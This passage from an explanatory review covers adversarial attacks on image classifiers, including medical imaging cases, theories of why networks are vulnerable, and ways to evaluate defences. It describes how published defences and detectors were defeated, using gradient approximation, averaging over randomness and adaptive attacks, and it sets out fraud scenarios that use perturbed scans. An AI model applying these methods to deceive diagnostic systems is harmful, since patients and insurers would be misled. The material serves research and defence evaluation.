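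These detectors were tested only against standard attacks, none of which was designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knows the detector can include its score in the search for a perturbation, much as Biggio and colleagues altered malicious PDF files to make them more like known harmless ones. Ma and colleagues expect attacks confined to diseased regions to be harder to detect.

*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of that kind. A separate network first marks the lesion, and the attack changes only the pixels inside it. It searches for changes that disrupt the features most important to a substitute model's diagnosis, and penalises those that disturb the image's texture. Li and colleagues report that the attack transfers better and is better concealed than earlier attacks. Concealment here mostly means preserving visible texture, which doesn't necessarily hide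 the attack from a detector that uses the network's internal values.

*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, a study of cancer images, is similarly limited, covering one network and only white-box attacks that follow the gradient. High detection scores from such tests are good evidence that a detector works against an attacker who uses standard software and doesn't know about the detector, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

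### Moving the outline of a thyroid nodule

Many medical models draw an outline instead of naming a disease. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, attacked a network that marks which pixels of an ultrasound image belong to a nodule, a lump in the thyroid gland. The usual measure for this task is the Dice score. If A is the set of pixels that the model marks and B the set that a radiologist marked,

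Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score is 1 if the two areas match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. If both areas contain 100 pixels and share 76 of them, the score is 0.76.

The data came from 192 nodules in 167 patients at one centre. Dietrich and McShannon trained the network on 140 nodules, used 21 to decide when to stop training, and attacked one image of each of the remaining 31. The network's average Dice score on the unaltered test images was 0.76. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the network's weights or design, but could submit 500 altered versions of an image and see the outline returned for each.

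Two attacks are based on the physics of ultrasound. Ultrasound images are full of speckle, a grainy pattern that varies with the brightness of the tissue. The speckle attack multiplies the image by similar grain, concentrated near the edge of the nodule. The frequency attack splits the image into waves of different widths and shifts the medium-width waves, which carry much of the tissue's texture. Both attacks try random settings and keep whichever lowers the Dice score most.

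The defences process the image before or during prediction and need no retraining. One blurs and filters the image, and another averages the predictions for five randomly resized and blurred copies. The ensemble defence also shifts the copies and adds noise and brightness changes, then gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority.

| Attack | No defence | Blur and filter | Five random copies | Weighted ensemble |
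|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Speckle | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Frequency | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Blurring and filtering recovered about 36% of the performance lost to the speckle attack, with almost no loss on unaltered images. None of the small gains against the frequency attack was statistically significant, but with 31 images the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects of that size, so it remains unclear whether the defences help against that attack.

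Two features of the design make the attacks look stronger than a real attacker's would be. The search measured its progress against the radiologist's outline, which an outsider wouldn't have. The perturbations were also large, with the speckle attack changing some pixels by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 69 brightness levels. Dietrich and McShannon call the change visually subtle because of a similarity index of 0.94 out of 1, but they didn't ask radiologists or sonographers to look for it.

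For comparison, they ran a general-purpose attack that changes one pixel at a time. It lowered the Dice score by only 0.01, and they suggest that attacks tailored to ultrasound may be much more effective. However, the general-purpose attack's perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of 0.29, against 5.9 for the speckle attack, and this difference in size could account for much of the gap in Dice score.

Dietrich and McShannon gave the defences an easy test. They created the altered images once, against the undefended network, and then passed them through each defence. An attacker who queries the defended system would optimise against the defence as well.

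### Compressed models for malaria microscopy

A clinic without a reliable internet connection may want to run a model on a phone attached to a microscope. Compression makes this practical by storing the network's weights as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested whether rounding the weights this way also protects against attacks. They used 27,558 images of red blood cells, half infected with malaria parasites, and a network called Swin-Tiny, which compares small patches of an image with one another. Compression reduced the network from 110 to 28 megabytes and left its accuracy at about 98%.

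Under FGSM, the compressed network kept an accuracy of 68%, while the original fell to 15%. Under PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.03 (about 8 brightness levels), the compressed network's accuracy fell to 0%. Hasan and colleagues attribute its apparent robustness to FGSM to gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. However, according to their published procedure, they computed the gradients for both attacks on the uncompressed network, where this rounding doesn't occur. The compressed network may therefore have kept its 68% accuracy only because one-step perturbations transfer poorly to it from the original. In either case, testing with FGSM alone would have made compression look like an effective defence when it isn't.

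Transfer from a different type of network was much less effective. Perturbations made for MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, left the compressed Swin-Tiny 81% accurate, even at a budget of about 26 levels. In Finlayson and colleagues' tests, where the substitute had the same design as the target, PGD by transfer left accuracy between 0.01% and 38%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but guessing the target's design seems to help an attacker a great deal. Finlayson and colleagues observe that the guess is often easy, because most successful medical classifiers start from one of a few public ImageNet networks.

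Stronger defences are hard to run on such devices. Hasan and colleagues estimate that a method that averages 100 noisy copies of each image would raise the time per image from 0.1 to about 10 seconds. Training on altered images shifts the extra computation to the developer. Hasan and colleagues cite work in which this training made a lung-nodule detector for CT scans more robust.

### Ordinary blur, noise and screenshots

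Scans also lose quality without any attacker. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a network that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, on 640 X-rays they had degraded in the ways that hospital equipment and software do.

| Change to the X-rays | Accuracy | Fractures found |
|---|---|---|
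| None | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| Random grey noise, standard deviation 1 level | 91.1% | 88.5% |
| Random grey noise, standard deviation 6 levels | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| Strongest blur | 72.0% | 84.1% |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 76.6% | 91.2% |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 53.9% |
| Low-resolution screenshot | 82.8% | 90.2% |

Random noise with a standard deviation of one level changes about a third of the pixels by more than one level, and it lowered the network's accuracy by one percentage point. In the chest X-ray test by Ma and colleagues, PGD could change each pixel by at most one level, yet it reduced accuracy from 94% to 0%. The two tests used different networks and images of different bones, but Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast between random noise and adversarial changes on handwritten digits.

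Ordinary image degradation can still do serious harm. Most kinds mainly caused false alarms, but contrast enhancement, which makes X-rays easier for people to read, made the network miss almost half the fractures. Hospitals can expect screenshots and changed display settings every day, so testing for them is worthwhile even if nobody attacks the model. Passing such a test doesn't show that the model can withstand deliberate perturbations.

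### Would anyone attack a medical scan?

Finlayson and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks on medical imaging models are a real threat because people could profit from them. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. The researchers expect insurers to require an algorithm's confirmation before paying for some procedures. A dermatologist could then add noise to pictures of harmless moles so that the algorithm approves surgery. An insurer could add noise to mildly positive eye images to avoid paying for treatment. If regulators let a model measure tumours, a company testing a cancer drug could make them seem to shrink.

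These attackers are insiders who handle the images as part of their work, so they don't need to break into a hospital network. What they can do depends on where they stand between the scanner and the diagnosis:

- At the scanner or camera, someone can put an adversarial patch on the lens, without touching any file.
- Once the image is a file, anyone who can edit it before the model receives it can add faint noise.
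- If the model runs as an online service, an ordinary user account may be enough to send the hundreds of test queries that a black-box attack needs. Dietrich and McShannon point out that limits on the number of queries would hinder this.

Sceptics can reply that fraud is easier without adversarial noise. Doctors already raise their income by choosing billing codes that pay more, and one Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary operations. Someone who can edit a scan could also replace it with another patient's. A faint perturbation also leaves the visible anatomy unchanged, so a doctor who reads the scan can still overrule the model.

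Finlayson and colleagues have a strong answer to the point about swapping. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software can detect a swap by comparing a new image with the patient's earlier ones. An image with adversarial noise passes that check because it still shows the right patient. They also expect attackers to choose borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree, so a human review would prove little. Some diagnoses may not get a doctor's review at all, since in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced its approval of the first imaging algorithm that makes a diagnosis without one.

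There is much less evidence that anyone has done this. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues made the argument in the journal Science in 2019, in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*. That year the Berkman Klein Center, where two of them worked, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". In 2026, Hasan and colleagues still described the threat as theoretical and weighed it against the patients a defence might harm. In their hypothetical case, making a malaria model robust lowers its accuracy from 98% to 92%, and patients die now because of the additional missed infections. On this evidence, the motive and the technical weakness are real, but they don't justify a large loss of diagnostic accuracy.

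Some precautions don't require that trade-off. Finlayson and colleagues propose that a scanner store a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a pixel. Checking the hash later would reveal noise added after capture, regardless of the model's weaknesses, but not a patch on the lens. Sending the raw image directly to an independent party for analysis would prevent both doctors and insurers from altering it. In the Science article, they also suggest that regulators assess a device's resistance to such attacks when they review it. They favour acting before the first documented case because hospital software is slow to change. In 2013, most US hospitals still recorded diagnoses with a coding system published in 1978.

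## Why are image classifiers so sensitive to small changes?

Researchers have known how to find adversarial perturbations for more than a decade, but they still disagree about why such small changes fool classifiers. The main explanations are that neural networks behave almost linearly, that training images contain faint patterns that predict the label, that spaces with thousands of dimensions have unusual geometry, and that robust classifiers need more training data.

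### Networks that are almost linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are sensitive to small changes because they are too linear. Designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, so tiny aligned changes add up as they do in a linear classifier. After Szegedy and colleagues discovered this sensitivity, some researchers had guessed that the networks were too non-linear or had overfitted, meaning they had learned accidental details of their training images.

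Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an image of a handwritten 4 step by step along the FGSM direction and recording the network's ten class scores. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions instead of scattered pockets, which helps explain why one perturbation can fool several networks.

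Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a much less linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored point. It misclassified 55.4% of digits altered by FGSM, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. A maxout network also gave some digit a probability above 50% on 98.35% of 10,000 random noise images, while the RBF network never did. An RBF unit's response fades as an input moves away from the training data, whereas a linear score keeps growing. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions the researchers tried were hard to train.

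If different networks all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. On adversarial examples made for a maxout network, when both that network and a linear softmax classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout and RBF networks agreed 54.3% of the time when both were wrong, far above the roughly 11% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over nine digits. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the RBF network is partly linear too, but the networks may also agree because they learned the same patterns from the same images.

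Linearity can't be the whole explanation. If the loss were linear within the perturbation budget, PGD would do no better than one FGSM step. It does much better, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Less linear classifiers have not proved more robust, according to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Linearity also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to faint changes.

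### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues propose that training images contain faint patterns that help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour a cat's ears over an invisible texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

For a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature f as any number computed from the image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. With E for the average over images, this means

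E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is a non-robust, or fragile, feature.

A made-up example with two numbers per image shows why a classifier would use a feature that a small change can reverse. Suppose the first number averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, a classifier using only the first is right 84% of the time, and one using only the second is right 98% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance. The weights are then 1 and 40, and the classifier is right 99% of the time.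 An attacker who shifts the second number by 0.2 towards the other class cuts its accuracy to 9%. If a classifier uses only the first number, shifting that number by 0.2 cuts its accuracy only from 84% to 79%.

To find out whether real adversarial perturbations use such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on normal images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class and used PGD to make the network output that class. The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5.
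3. They relabelled the altered image with the target class, so that a person might see a cat labelled "ship".
4. They trained a new network on the relabelled images only, then tested it on normal images with correct labels.

One version of the experiment used random target classes. The other always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". Both versions were run on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

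| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes in that subset are dogs. The next-class version is the stricter test, because a network that had learned the visible shapes would call normal cats "deer" and score close to 0%. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a great deal from the faint perturbations, and what it learned also worked on real images.

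Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove fragile features from the data. They used a network made robust by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the robust network's second-last layer produced nearly the same values for both. The rebuilt images mainly contain what the robust network responds to. As a control, they also rebuilt images with an ordinary network. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for perturbations limited in ℓ2 norm.

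| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, so the data must be part of the cause. Fragile features could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar images would learn similar features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the next-class images, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from those images.

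### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The online journal Distill published six replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two respondents, Goh and Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the next-class result.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations also carry traces of robust features. PGD towards "ship" might make an image look very slightly more like a ship, and with random labels nothing else visible would predict the label. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only robust features. In the random version, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images, compared with a total of 63.3%, so robust features explain a fair part of that result. Goh gives the total as 88%, but that matches the ImageNet figure, not the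 CIFAR-10 one. In the next-class version, the classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so robust features don't explain that result.

Wallace argues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) that the experiment is one case of a wider pattern, since a new network can also learn to classify real images from another network's mistakes, or from its answers on an unrelated dataset. The relabelled images might therefore just transmit what the first network had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. The images must instead transmit features, and these would be useless on real images if the perturbations had used only the first network's quirks. This answers the objection, but it also means the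 experiment reveals only the fragile features that the first network had already learned.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer, and new networks trained on them couldn't classify real images. Nakkiran also showed that networks can become vulnerable on data without any fragile features if some training labels are wrong or the network overfits. Engstrom and colleagues accept both findings. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing other faults won't remove those.

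### Distances in high dimensions and the need for data

Some researchers argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable in spaces with thousands of dimensions, in work that includes *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Ilyas and colleagues summarise the proofs as showing that, for certain data distributions, any decision boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust.

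In a simple case, each input is a point with 3,072 coordinates drawn independently from a standard bell curve. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, for any classifier that is wrong on 1% of these points, at least half of all points lie within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33 of an error. That distance is small compared with a typical point's distance from the centre, which is about 55.

These proofs depend on how the data are distributed, and photographs aren't spread evenly in all directions as these points are. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets. Geometry may set some limit on robustness, but it can't explain why ordinary networks are so much less robust than other networks on the same images.

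Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust classifier can require far more data than learning an accurate one. In their model, the classes are bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions. A single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows at least as fast as √d, so quadrupling the number of pixels at least doubles it. The proof applies to this model and not to photographs, but it fits with Salvatore and colleagues' observation that adding artificial images from diffusion models, a type of image generator, has made networks more robust. However, a shortage of data doesn't explain the relabelling experiment, because perturbations that only exploited gaps in the training data would carry no information about the target class.

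### Images that a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images that a network gives a particular label with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set for a label such as "cat", they start from random noise, change it along the gradient to raise the label's probability, and stop once it passes 0.9. They then estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples vary.

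One of their measures is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their main directions of variation:

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance. Another measure of dimension, two nearest neighbours (2NN), compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that the second distance is more than μ times the first is μ⁻ᵈ. The second distance is therefore at least 10% larger for 39% of samples in 10 dimensions, but for only 0.007% in 100. 2NN underestimates high dimensions when there are too few samples, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

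| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | 2NN |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident images, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Confident images, ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

The maximum participation ratio for CIFAR-10 is 3,072. The contrast is even larger on ImageNet, where the ratio was about 20 for natural images and more than 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for an ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption, gave similarly high values for a bedroom caption and for a string of random letters.

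Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every image lies close to every class. They illustrate this with a randomly placed ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared ℓ2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random images differ by 1/6 per dimension in squared distance, on average, and the ellipsoid can't reduce the gap in the D − d directions in which it is flat. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, still 14 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The model therefore shows why extra dimensions bring the set closer, but not why such tiny perturbations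 succeed.

They then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. In the more robust networks, the sets had fewer dimensions and were further from random images. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. For a few classes in the most robust networks, including dogs and horses, some samples that started as noise became recognisable pictures.

The sampling method may produce part of this correlation. Strictly speaking, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9. The estimates instead reflect how many directions the samples vary in, and the samples start as noise, which varies in every direction. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops early and the samples are still mostly noise. A million images of pure noise would also have a participation ratio of about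 3,060.

A correlation across networks also can't show that lower dimension causes robustness, since adversarial training could produce both. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.2% still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, so a network can become much more robust while some of its sets remain almost full-dimensional. A better test would be to train networks to shrink these sets directly and measure whether the networks become more robust.

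### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations cover different parts of the problem. Near-linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes add up inside a network, and fragile features explain why training makes the network sensitive to those changes. Ilyas and colleagues note that a network that must ignore fragile features gets less information from each image, so it needs more data. Overfitting and wrong labels can create further adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a cause, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

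The relabelling experiment rules out overfitting as the only cause. Fairly robust networks exist, so high-dimensional geometry alone cannot explain why ordinary networks are so fragile.

Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features can't be the full explanation, because making a network robust shrinks the whole set of images it classifies confidently, rather than just making it ignore some features. But the two accounts may describe the same change, though Salvatore and colleagues don't test this. If a network stops responding to thousands of faint patterns, a search that starts from noise has fewer ways to raise the probability of "cat", and the images it finds will have more in common.

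### Do people share the weakness?

Researchers can't compute gradients through a person's visual system, so they can only test whether images made for networks also affect people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would choose. They scored well above chance on most of the images. People can therefore perceive some of what misleads a network, but correctly guessing the network's label doesn't mean they would mislabel the image themselves.

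*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which images optimised to control a robust network also influenced people's behaviour. It also mentions Kriegeskorte's (2015) suggestion that each person may have their own adversarial examples, which remain unknown because experimenters can't optimise images against an individual brain. Transfer attacks on networks are usually weaker than direct ones, so people may seem resistant partly because they haven't been attacked directly.

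Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks categorise images as people do. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures to which two robust ImageNet networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

Each of the four networks matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, while the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' scores had to average 50% because the two networks being compared always gave opposite answers. A network that categorised pictures as people do would still have scored about 86%, and the others less, but none scored above 51.3%.

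Seventeen other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures offer a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these networks, those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree more closely with people. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training only constrains a network's outputs near natural images, and their pictures lay outside that region. The result therefore shows that a network can resist small perturbations and still categorise images differently from people, but it doesn't show whether people are sensitive to such perturbations.

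## How can one tell whether a defence works?

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true value, so a defence that survives one attack may still fail against a better one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack refutes a defence, while its designers would have to show that no attack can succeed. That requires a mathematical proof, which Carlini and Wagner note is much harder to obtain than an attack.

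### Stopping an attack without becoming robust

A defence can cause gradient masking by enlarging the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat the scores 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ostrich", and its designer multiplies all scores by 100. The highest score stays the highest, so every image keeps its label and the adversarial examples are the same as before. But softmax now gives "cat" a probability of 1 minus about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which a computer rounds to 1. The loss is then 0 and stays 0 when any pixel changes slightly, so PGD has no gradient to follow. An attacker can recover the original gradient by dividing the scores by 100.

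Randomness can also cause gradient masking. Suppose a defence resizes each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient changes each time. If a pixel's average gradient is +1 and the random part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, a single measurement has the wrong sign 37% of the time. PGD then makes slow progress, even if some perturbation would fool the model at nearly every size.

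### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, proposed by Papernot and colleagues, enlarged a network's scores in much the same way, as a side effect of its training. Early tests suggested that it reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with a softmax that divides every score by a temperature T, for example 100.
2. Use this network to relabel the training images with probabilities, such as 80% "seven" and 20% "one".
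3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, again dividing its scores by T.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, with T set to 1.

The designers hoped that the softer labels would prevent overfitting. However, a network whose scores are divided by 100 in training learns to make them about 100 times larger, and the division stops after training. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the absolute scores, which averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Most of the distilled network's gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

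The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the scores instead of the probabilities, and it succeeded on 100% of the test images. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal. The CIFAR-10 increase is more than marginal, but distillation gives far less protection than one would expect from a 0.5% success rate.

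They also varied the temperature, T. In the original tests on MNIST, raising T from 1 to 100 had reduced an older attack's success from 91% to 0.5%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, T had no effect on the average perturbation needed, so raising it had only disabled the older attack. FGSM kept failing even after they divided the scores by T, and they could not explain why.

### Broken gradients at one conference

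Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, whose designers had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that the defence's own design had broken. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below what the designers had claimed.

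The seven defences broke gradients in three ways. Some contained a step without a usable slope, such as rounding. Others behaved randomly. A few ran a network repeatedly on its own output, which multiplies so many slopes together that the result shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

The remedy for a step without a usable slope is to replace it with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Raising a pixel from 0.62 to 0.63 changes nothing, so the measured slope is zero. After a few more steps the pixel reaches 0.66 and rounds to 0.7 instead of 0.6, so over a longer distance the output does follow the input. The attacker therefore runs the real rounding step g to get the prediction, but treats its slope as 1 when working backwards:

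∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation. Its gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

Against a random defence, the attacker runs the defence several times at each step and averages the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation. In the example above, averaging 10 measurements reduces the chance of a wrong sign from 37% to 15%, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.04%. Against a defence that uses a long loop, the attacker can restrict the search to images that the loop would leave unchanged, which takes the loop out of the calculation.

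Thermometer encoding, one of the defeated defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to about 8 brightness levels. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the encoding reduced this to 0%. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had seemed to reach 80%, but the same attack reduced this to 30%. That is lower than adversarial training achieves alone, because the designers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding weakened.

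Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Its designers had called a stronger attack that covered many more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% by averaging over those choices. They used a strict test, counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

### Attacks designed for one defence

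Athalye and colleagues recommend testing every defence with an adaptive attack. The attacker designs this attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and is limited only by the threat model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020.

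To find out whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences, each based on a different idea, from three leading conferences. Their attacks showed that all thirteen were substantially less robust than claimed, and that most were no more robust than an undefended model. The table gives four CIFAR-10 examples. The perturbation budget is about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

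| Defence | Idea | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest values in each layer, so that the loss jumps | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combine networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | Train several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 48.4% | 0% |
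| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Train one detector per class to reject altered images | 55% | 37% |

The reasons for the overestimates varied. With k-Winners-Take-All, the gradient is valid only over a tiny distance, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged it over 20,000 random points near the image. The defence based on error-correcting codes applied a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient numerically unstable, and removing the unnecessary operations made it stable again. The original attack on the asymmetrical detectors was weaker than it could have been because it tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, when it needed to fool only one.

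Tramèr and colleagues needed no new idea to break the diverse ensemble, because its designers had tested it with only 10 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Running the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. The researchers then added an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, and repeating it reduced accuracy to 0%.

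Detectors can fail too. One of the thirteen defences adds noise to an image and rejects it if the scores change in an unusual way. It seemed to catch 71.4% of adversarial examples, because PGD produces unusually confident errors and the Carlini-Wagner attack produces errors so close to the boundary that noise upsets them. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searched for a perturbed image x′ with nearly the same scores, by minimising

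‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

When this attack averaged over the noise, it always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the examples. A similar attack might also work against the detectors that Ma and colleagues tested on medical images.

All the tools for these attacks already existed. Tramèr and colleagues blame the failures on how designers tested their defences, often with an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen.

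### Warning signs of a faulty test

Some results are impossible or very unlikely if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM beats an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. With thermometer encoding and adversarial training, examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
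- Accuracy stays above zero no matter how large the budget is.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The defence based on error-correcting codes showed the third sign. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Its designers nevertheless reported almost 40% accuracy at that budget and presented the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking.

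Tramèr and colleagues look for other oddities, such as large gaps between attacks that should perform similarly. In one paper, two versions of PGD succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, though their success rates normally differ by a few percentage points. The code turned out to omit the step that takes the sign of the gradient.

Showing none of the five signs is still only weak evidence that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case of broken gradients. They are mainly concerned with defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

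### AutoAttack and RobustBench

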